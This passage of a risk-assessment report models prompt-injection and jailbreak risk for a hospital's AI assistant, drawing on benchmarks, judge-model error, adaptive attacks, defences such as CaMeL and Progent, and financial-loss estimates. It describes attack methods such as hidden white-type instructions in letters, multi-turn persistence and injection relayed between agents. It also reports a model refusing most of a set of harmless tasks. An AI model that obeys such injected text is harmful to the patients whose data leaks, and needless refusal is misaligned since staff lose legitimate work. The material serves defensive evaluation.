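The correlation measures how similar the results for one letter are. If it is 0.5, the hospital's 200 runs are equivalent to about 36 independent trials (200 ÷ 5.5). Running each of the twenty letters 100 times would make 2,000 runs but raise the effective sample only to about 40. Testing 200 different letters once each would give an effective sample of up to 200. Repetition is still useful for measuring how reliably one particular letter works.

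### Requests, settings and conversations

A test needs requests that would be harmful to grant. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that some asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be clearly against OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering harmless requests raises a model's attack success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong. A hospital or bank also needs attacks that fit its own work, such as those in the *JAMA Network Open* study of injection attacks on medical advice or in FinRedTeamBench for finance.

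Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, also affects the result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or compliance) across the twenty runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share that changed across seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Copyright requests were especially unstable, which suggests that verdicts vary most where the line between harmless and harmful is unclear.

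Larsen found the lowest compliance at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers became less coherent. In Chouldechova and colleagues' runs, raising the temperature left the single-response success rate at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But it moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which an attacker with 49 tries can exploit. A developer who tries each request only once could therefore report that temperature makes no difference, even though it helps a persistent attacker.

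Other settings matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. All these numbers describe one model, and the hospital could use them only if it knew which setting resembled its own assistant.

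The length of the conversation can change which model looks safest. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker persisted after a refusal. Many of these attacks were jailbreaks in the sense used here, although the headline calls them prompt injection, since the methods included role play and the content included hate speech.

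| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-prompt attacks succeed less often against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6, but attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) attributes this change to a single configuration flag. The conversation rates are imprecise because the samples are small. If the conversations were split evenly, each model had about 97, which gives GPT-5.4 a confidence interval of roughly 17% to 34%, so its true rate could be close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Nova Micro's rate fell too much between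 single prompts and conversations for sampling error to explain, which shows that longer attacks aren't always more effective.

### The judge's mistakes

A person can read a few dozen responses, but a large test needs a program to decide which attacks succeeded. Older studies searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any response without one as a success. Many recent studies use a language model, called a judge model, to read each response and decide whether the attack succeeded.

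In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used three methods to judge whether eight attacks on three small open models succeeded. The methods were a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the model Qwen3 following written criteria for specific and convincing answers. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks.

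| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation has the highest success rate of the eight attacks when judged by phrase search and the lowest when judged by Qwen3. In one set of 50 translated responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker either. Nobody had labelled the responses to the other attacks by hand, so the disagreement between the two judges shows that the rates depend on the judge, but not which judge is right.

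*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models, used one judge to pick out 6,642 responses that looked harmful, and had people rate them from 1 to 5. Four other judges then performed close to chance on a balanced selection. On plain requests, one of them was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't fix the problem, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

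The "coin flip" result applies to difficult cases. A judge had already flagged every response in the sample, which excluded the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal test, so a judge's accuracy across a whole test could be much higher. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful, and a reported success rate of 60% would fall to 13%. If the percentages are correct, it would fall to 47%. The researchers' remark that there were fewer responses at higher harm ratings fits the counts better.

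Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge error in a formula:

expected measured rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × true failure rate)

The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. If these rates are 90% and 10%, and attacks on a model actually succeed 2% of the time, the measured success rate will be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.6%, and most of the recorded successes will be false positives. False positives matter most for the safest models, because these have few real successes to outnumber them.

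The judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successful attacks on the first model and count failed attacks as successes on the second.

The more times an attack is attempted, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count it as successful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100, which is also the chance that an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false positives in one comparison, an attack that relies on many attempts went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses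 for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The hospital can avoid much of this trouble because its testers can check the messaging tool's log to see whether the assistant sent a dummy record to an outside address. They need a judge model only for harms in the text itself, such as dangerous advice.

### Current tests of agents

For agents that read outside material, the most informative developer figures come from Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) gives injection success after one attempt and after fifteen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Anthropic's models and several rivals:

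| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer operation, and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Opus 5's 0.2% can therefore be compared with Opus 4.8's result, but not with Opus 4.5's 4.7%, which was measured on the older benchmark. Although the new benchmark has many attacks, it has few scenarios, and none will match the hospital's referral letters exactly.

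OpenAI and Google have published less than Anthropic about prompt injection, according to a VentureBeat comparison of documents from the first half of 2026. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results for four settings and several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

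Independent testing has filled part of that gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injections succeeded within fifteen attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The system card's 2.0% for Opus 5 would have put it ahead of Google's models, so readers probably shouldn't combine the system card and the tracker into one ranking.

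A low score on one benchmark also doesn't rule out a weakness elsewhere. The security vendor PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is too strong as worded, because Gray Swan also recorded successful attacks, at a rate of 2.5%. Still, longer tasks with more documents may well expose failures that short ones miss.

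### Attackers that adapt

Replaying a fixed set of attacks does not test how a determined attacker would adapt after a failure. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence or to the model's earlier answers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to do this automatically. It sends a prompt, observes the result and revises the next attempt. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share.

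Against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded on 0.05% of attempts. This rate is not directly comparable with the 84%, which is the share of scenarios in which indirect injections succeeded. OpenAI had also trained its recent models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists an attacker like the one it trained against, but a different attacker may do better. On the benchmark in Anthropic's system card, the same model failed within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, that figure would be about 0.7%.

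Some testers measure the attacker's effort instead. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models to find universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is known only to be above $14,200. These jailbreaks are for obtaining dangerous knowledge, and their costs can't be converted into a price for stealing a patient's record. Still, a cost is easier than a percentage to compare with what an attacker stands to gain, and that comparison affects whether anyone tries.

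### How often anyone tries

Estimating the first factor in the likelihood product requires other evidence, such as incident records and scans of the internet. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises searches for hidden instructions on public web pages that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026. Google examined an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month and found pranks and harmless notes as well as attempts to steal data, delete files or manipulate search results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

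These findings show that people are planting injections outside laboratories, and what some of them want. The hospital's testers could copy the hiding methods, such as text one pixel high, into their own letters. But the scans count pages, and a page does no harm until a suitable agent reads it. Page counts can also overstate the number of attackers, because one template may be copied across a hundred sites. Google's scan covered static websites, so it doesn't measure how many hostile PDFs arrive in a clinic's mail.

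Incident databases have the gaps noted earlier in OWASP's count and also omit most failed attempts. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more attacks, more assistants in use or better detection.

The hospital's own mail is the most relevant record, but one year without a detected attack doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Suppose staff search every incoming letter for hidden text and find none in twelve months. If hostile letters arrive independently at a steady average rate, that rate could still be about three a year, by the same reasoning that allows a 3% success rate after 100 clean trials. At three a year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one in the next twelve months. Several years of records, or records pooled from similar clinics, would narrow the range, provided the search can detect the methods attackers use now.

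## Defences and the risk they leave

The hospital can't control how many hostile letters people send, but it can change what happens after one arrives. Moia and colleagues sort defences by the phase of development or operation in which a team applies them. Sorting them by the step of the attack they act on is more useful for calculating likelihood. Some defences keep the letter from reaching the model, some make the model less likely to comply, and others prevent harm after it complies.

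### Cleaning the data and training the model

Developers clean training data by removing duplicates and personal details, recording where each item came from, and scanning for planted material. Removing duplicates also reduces memorisation. Cleaning doesn't slow the finished assistant, but it misses planted text that looks ordinary, and strict rules can discard legitimate rare material, such as notes on unusual diseases.

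The hospital can take similar care over its own document store. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list source allowlists, labels that record each document's origin, and checks for outdated material. A letter from a practice on the allowlist can still contain a hidden instruction.

Developers can also train the model on many examples of injected instructions, rewarding answers that ignore them and follow the user's request. This adds no delay, but a model trained to be wary may refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attacks. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse far less in ordinary use. Trained resistance can also fail on attacks unlike the training examples.

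### Filters, markers, approval and monitoring

An input filter is a separate program that checks text before the model receives it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. A filter that uses a small classifier is fast. Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025) measured an extra 4.8 milliseconds per request for theirs in *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*.

False alarms can stop an agent from completing its tasks, as well as delay it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in which outside material contained helpful instructions, such as a request to log in first. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, flagged these as attacks so often that agents completed almost no tasks. The hospital could have the same problem, because referral letters contain many such instructions ("please repeat the blood test in six weeks").

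Developers can also try to separate instructions from data within the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text with special characters or an encoding, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both add only a little text, so they need little extra computation. But the model receives these additions in the same stream as the attack and may ignore them.

Output filters check a reply or a tool call before it takes effect, and could, for example, block a message that contains a patient number. The user has to wait for the check, and the filter will sometimes block a legitimate message. Simple rules are quick but miss synonyms, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own rules. A filter that reads only the final reply will miss a record that the assistant sent earlier through a tool.

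With human approval, a member of staff confirms an action before the application carries it out. If the assistant sends 400 messages a day and each check takes 30 seconds, staff spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on approval. Staff who approve hundreds of harmless messages may stop reading them. Approval also fails if the screen shows only the model's description of the message, because the injected instruction may have influenced that description too. The hospital should display the address and attachment taken directly from the tool call.

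Monitoring uses logs and alerts to detect attacks in progress or soon afterwards. It requires storage and staff time, and the logs may themselves contain patient data. It often can't prevent the first disclosure, but it can stop a second and help the hospital work out whose records leaked.

### Results under adaptive attack

The strongest evidence against many of these defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at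 least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less help. Its program rewrites an injection over a few rounds and learns only whether each version worked. Across ten defences and five models, the study found that fixed tests often greatly overstated protection.

The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on five defences. The models and attackers differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The last row comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

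| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
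| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

Nasr and colleagues also attacked PIGuard, using the filter's confidence scores to guide their search, and succeeded 71% of the time. The gap between 28.0% and 71% reflects differences in the attackers and the models, so the hospital cannot copy a single residual success rate for PIGuard into its register.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources and didn't measure how much effort each defence adds. The sender of a referral letter has far fewer resources, so the 95% figure for spotlighting isn't an estimate of how many hostile letters would get past it. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed test can't be recorded as the residual risk from an attacker who is prepared to keep trying.

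Progent's result looks better, but the test was small. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe averaged three runs on one small open model with one hand-written adaptive attack. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent than the fixed attacks did, so it may not have been very strong. Ma and colleagues provide better support. They adaptively attacked five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and only Progent still kept the rate near zero.

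### Limiting what a compromised model can do

Unlike the other four, Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the task needs and which values they may receive, rather than trying to recognise hostile text or make the model ignore it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) classes detection and trained resistance as heuristics, which can't give a firm guarantee. A fixed rule outside the model can give one if the rule is right and the application enforces it on every call.

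In the hospital's calculation, filters and training lower the chance that the model complies, while limits on tools lower the chance that harm follows if it does. The earlier estimate was 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70, or about 10% a year. If the hospital let the messaging tool send only to known addresses, and this reduced the last factor from 0.70 to 0.02, the estimate would fall to about 0.3%. Even if attackers found a letter that the model always obeyed, it would be 0.40 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.02, or about 0.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why limits on tools depend less on how well the model resists.

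CaMeL, a more thorough design from 2025, uses two models. The privileged model receives the nurse's request but never the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has a quarantined model extract a summary and a date, and books the appointment. The quarantined model reads the letter but has no tools. The application then runs the program. The hidden instruction can corrupt the summary or the date, but it can't add a step that sends a message, because the privileged model wrote the steps without seeing the letter.

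This protects the sequence of actions but not the data they use. If the nurse asked the assistant to email a reply to the address in the letter, the program would already include a step to send email, and the attacker could supply the address. CaMeL therefore labels data with its origin and who may read it, and checks those labels before each tool call. The hospital has to write the policies for these checks, and the labels can be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such systems usually trust whatever the user types, so if the nurse pasted the letter into the conversation, the system would treat the attacker's text as a trusted request.

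The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator included a summary of database text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the notification agent send private data to an outsider. Their solution passes instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

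Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this protocol with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the new protocol. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). The rate for GPT-5.5 was zero even without protection, so the test can't measure any benefit for that model, and the argument for protecting it with CaMeL depends on CaMeL's structure. The attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against adaptive ones. They also note that their software can miss some indirect ways in which outside data influences a supposedly trusted value.

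### What the limits cost

The most favourable figure for CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and managing email. Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which raises the cost of using a rented model and probably makes it slower.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on 112 industrial equipment tasks in which a coordinator assigned work to four specialist agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding their protocol for communication between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. With 112 tasks, each model's completion rate is uncertain by up to about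 nine points either way, so the small extra loss from the protocol could be due to chance, but the larger loss from CaMeL appeared for every model.

Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. If the referral letter asks for a blood test before the appointment, an ordinary assistant can add a step to order one, but CaMeL can't unless its program already allowed for that. Li and colleagues count only six AgentDojo tasks that require this kind of replanning, which probably makes the loss on AgentDojo look small. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require it, and CaMeL's completion rate dropped sharply. Progent also did badly on AgentDyn, because it is hard to write accurate rules for a large set of tools, and AgentDyn has about 33 per task compared with about 20 in AgentDojo.

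The hospital may not want its assistant to order blood tests because of an instruction in a letter. If so, some of the lost usefulness comes from a restriction the hospital would have chosen anyway. The loss is more serious for open-ended work, where the user can't say in advance which actions are needed.

Open-ended requests are also harder to protect. Ma and colleagues divided tasks into those in which the user specifies everything, those in which outside material supplies details such as a date, and those in which outside material determines the action. Attacks succeeded much more often in the last group. "Deal with this letter" belongs to that group because it lets the letter's sender choose the action, whereas "Book the follow-up that this letter recommends" leaves only the details open. The hospital could therefore reduce its risk by giving staff a few specific commands instead of an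 empty text box.

### Live risk scoring

The defences so far are either on or off. Zhang and colleagues propose a score that changes during use and switches on stronger defences as it rises. They describe three static indicators: the frequency of sensitive words, the distribution of biased words, and the share of abusive requests. Two dynamic indicators track the current risk level and the share of abnormal calls to the application's interface, such as opening more than five medical records in a minute.

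They set the weights with the entropy weight method, which calculates them from the data instead of asking experts. For each indicator, the method rescales the readings from n periods to run from 0 to 1, then converts them to shares of their total:

x′ = (x − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

p = x′ ÷ sum of all x′

It then calculates the entropy E, which is high if the total is spread evenly over the periods and low if a few periods account for most of it. The weight W is larger when the entropy is lower:

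E = −(1 ÷ ln n) × sum of (p × ln p)

W = (1 − E) ÷ sum of (1 − E) over all indicators

Suppose the hospital records two indicators for four hours:

| Hour | Sensitive words per 1,000 | Rescaled | Abnormal calls | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2% | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 12% | 1.00 |

The rescaled word counts add up to 2.25, so their shares are 0, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, and their entropy is 0.765. Abnormal calls occur mostly in the fourth hour, which gives a lower entropy of 0.325. (A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy.) The weights are:

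sensitive words: (1 − 0.765) ÷ (0.235 + 0.675) = 0.26

abnormal calls: (1 − 0.325) ÷ (0.235 + 0.675) = 0.74

Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.409 and 0.591 for the same two indicators. Their experiments use only these two in the combined score:

risk = 0.409 × sensitive words + 0.591 × abnormal calls

They then use a risk matrix from the security company NSFOCUS to choose a response:

| Level | Risk score | Abnormal calls | Response |
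|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.35 | Below 10% | Ordinary monitoring |
| Medium | 0.35 to below 0.60 | 10% to below 15% | Mask sensitive data |
| High | 0.60 to below 0.75 | 15% to below 20% | Return to an earlier model |
| Critical | 0.75 or more | 20% or more | Block in real time |

The score also adjusts three layers of defence. A classifier and a set of rules check the input for malicious requests. If the score stays at 0.6 or above for three rounds of a conversation, the system blocks the conversation and asks a person to review it. Staff label the intercepted attacks, and the developers retrain the model on them every 24 hours, adding random noise to protect the privacy of the training data. Rules and a second classifier check the output text.

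Some of these adjustments work against their purpose. When the score reaches 0.75, the output check relies more on its rules, which are faster but miss synonyms. A riskier setting also raises the threshold for abnormal calls. For medical systems, the formula raises it from the normal 15% to 18% when the setting's risk is 1, so it takes more abnormal calls to trigger a response where the danger is greater. The matrix can also give conflicting ratings. In the fourth hour of the example, the score of 1.00 is critical but the abnormal call rate of 12% is only medium, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain which rating should apply.

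### What the scoring experiments establish

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on four A100 graphics processors, with public datasets, attacks generated by GPT-4, and anonymised industry data. Their main results are:

| Measure | Baseline | With their system |
|---|---|---|
| Response time for role-play attacks | 210 ms | 50 ms |
| False positive rate | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks intercepted at the input | 37% | 89% |
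| Success of membership inference | 28% | 3.8% |
| Text traced to its source after tampering | 72% | 94.7% |
| Samples processed per second | 1,200 | 984 |

They don't report how many attacks they used. If the 89% came from 100 attacks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 94%, and with fewer attacks it would be wider. The baseline for false positives is also unclear. They attribute the 8.7% both to static assessment and to GUARDIAN, another defence system, but elsewhere they give GUARDIAN's rate as 8.2%. None of the experiments uses an attacker who adapts to the score.

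The paper does not compare entropy weights with equal weights, which would be the obvious test of the method. The formula does not use information about which periods contained attacks. It gives more weight to indicators that are low in most periods and high in a few, whatever the reason. It also ignores the size of the variation, because rescaling stretches a range of 5.0 to 5.1 as far as a range of 5 to 50. If an indicator never changes, the formula divides by zero.

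Suppose the hospital later discovers that the abnormal calls in the fourth hour came from a routine export of appointments, and that the white-type letter had taken effect in the second hour. The weights would stay the same. The attack would score only 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.13, while the export would score 1.00 and the system would block it. The letter causes one ordinary-looking message from a legitimate account, so neither indicator is likely to rise much.

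Entropy weighting is attractive because a new system has few confirmed attacks to learn better weights from. The hospital can test the weighting by sending its own hostile letters through a copy of the assistant and checking whether the score separates those periods from normal ones better than it would with equal weights. Until then, the hospital should treat the score only as an alarm setting.

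### Why layers don't simply multiply

Suppose tests show that an input filter misses 10% of hostile letters and that, without the filter, the model follows 10% of all hostile letters. Multiplying the two rates gives a residual success rate of 1%, but this is correct only if a letter that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to work on the model.

In a made-up test of 1,000 letters, 800 are crude and 200 are carefully written. Both layers stop every crude letter, but each misses half of the careful ones. Each layer's overall miss rate is therefore 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Of the 100 careful letters that pass the filter, the model obeys 50, even if the two layers fail independently on letters of that type:

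success rate with both layers = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

This is five times the 1% estimate. The second factor must be the model's compliance rate for letters that have already passed the filter, which testing the model separately can't measure. An attacker who learns to write only careful letters will succeed 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% of the time, although neither layer has changed.

The overlap is likely when two layers look for the same thing. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that "point defenses rarely compose". A rule that limits the messaging tool to known addresses is more plausibly independent of a filter, because the wording of the letter doesn't affect it. But one mistake can still defeat both. If the hospital wrongly lists a criminal's address as belonging to a trusted practice, the filter may skip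 the letter and the tool may accept the address.

The hospital should therefore test its layers together, using attacks adapted to the whole system, and record how far each attack gets. If it can't, it should count only the protection from its strongest layer. In the example, that gives an estimated residual success rate of 10%, which is cautious for that mix of letters but too low for an attacker who sends only carefully written ones.

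### When a change invalidates the assessment

Every test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, data and defences. If one of these changes, the hospital has to repeat the tests that depended on it:

| Change | What the hospital must reassess |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retrains the model | How often it complies, alone and behind the filter, and how many legitimate tasks it completes |
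| A developer adds a tool or widens a permission | Possible harms, and the chance that nothing stops them |
| The assistant starts to read a new source | Who can reach the model, and which data it should trust |
| Someone changes a filter or its threshold | Missed attacks, false alarms and the combined result of all layers |
| The hospital splits the assistant into several agents | Whether the separation of instructions and data still holds |
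| Researchers publish a stronger attack | How often the model complies, even though the hospital has changed nothing |

Changing the model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed, even when both models come from the same vendor. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, the same fixed attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5. A newer model isn't always safer, because further training can weaken its safeguards. The daily retraining that Zhang and colleagues propose would change the model every 24 hours, so a yearly red-team test would cover a version the hospital had used for at most a day.

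Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of checks after each update. These can find a serious fault quickly, but a small set can't detect a modest change. If two of 100 hostile letters worked before an update and five work after it, the difference could easily be chance. If developers reuse the same letters for months, they may tune the assistant to resist those letters while new ones still work. The hospital needs to add fresh attacks and keep some hidden from its developers.

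Some test results still hold after a change of model. If the messaging tool's own code rejects unknown addresses, it will reject them whichever model makes the request, so the hospital only has to confirm that the update did not change that code or its address list. A new tool requires new tests, even if the model and every existing defence stay the same. For example, if a developer lets the assistant create calendar invitations with guests from outside the hospital, it could send a patient's details in an invitation without using the messaging tool. The hospital should withdraw its earlier approval until it has tested that route.

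## Converting test results into expected financial loss

Tests can show how often a hostile letter works with and without a defence. To decide whether that defence is worth, say, £25,000 a year, the hospital's managers also need to estimate how much money it is likely to save.

The usual source for this kind of calculation is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The model in the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides risk into loss event frequency (how often losses happen) and loss magnitude (how large they are). Loss event frequency depends on the number of attacks in a period and on susceptibility, the chance that an attack causes a loss. Loss magnitude has a primary part, such as the cost of investigating a leak, and a secondary part that comes from other people's reactions, such as fines and lawsuits. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

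expected yearly loss = attacks a year × chance that an attack succeeds × average loss per success

Susceptibility combines all the factors that were multiplied after the attempt in the hospital's earlier likelihood calculation. A yearly count of attempts replaces the probability of an attempt, so the calculation can account for more than one attack a year.

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies the method to generative AI in five steps, beginning with understanding the organisation's exposure and ending with a decision. The institute recommends expressing results as ranges of probabilities, although a single value for each input makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

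### A worked example

Suppose the testers send 48 different hostile letters to a copy of the assistant, and 11 lead to a disclosure. Laplace's rule of succession converts the count into a probability:

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2) = 12 ÷ 50 = 24%

The rule follows from assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. It is most useful when no attack succeeds. If the testers limit the messaging tool to known addresses and none of the 48 letters works, the rule gives an estimated success rate of 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, so the hospital doesn't record the attack as impossible after a short test.

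In this example, which uses invented figures, the assessors estimate that two hostile letters arrive each year and that each disclosure costs £40,000. Keeping the address list up to date costs £25,000 a year in staff time.

expected loss without the control = 2 × 0.24 × £40,000 = £19,200

expected loss with the control = 2 × 0.02 × £40,000 = £1,600

Expected loss is an average over many possible years. The hospital would never lose exactly £19,200, and in most years it would lose nothing. A loss exceedance curve gives a fuller picture by plotting the chance that the yearly loss is greater than each amount. If letters arrive independently at a steady average rate, some points on the two curves are:

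| Yearly loss greater than | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 38% | 3.9% |
| £40,000 | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| £80,000 | 1.3% | 0.001% |

Real losses vary in size, so analysts usually produce the curve by Monte Carlo simulation. A program simulates a year thousands of times, drawing the attacks and losses at random each time, and counts how many of those years have total losses above each amount.

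The return on a control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's cost:

(£19,200 − £1,600) ÷ £25,000 = 0.70

A return below 1 means the control costs more than it is expected to save. An older measure, return on security investment, subtracts the cost before dividing, so the same control would score −0.30. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes that measure and the Gordon-Loeb model, in which the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the hospital, that ceiling is about £7,100. The model assumes that the organisation has already found the best measures for any given budget, which is much of what the hospital is trying to work out.

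On these figures, the hospital should reject the control. If twenty letters arrive each year instead of two, the expected loss is £192,000 without the control and £16,000 with it:

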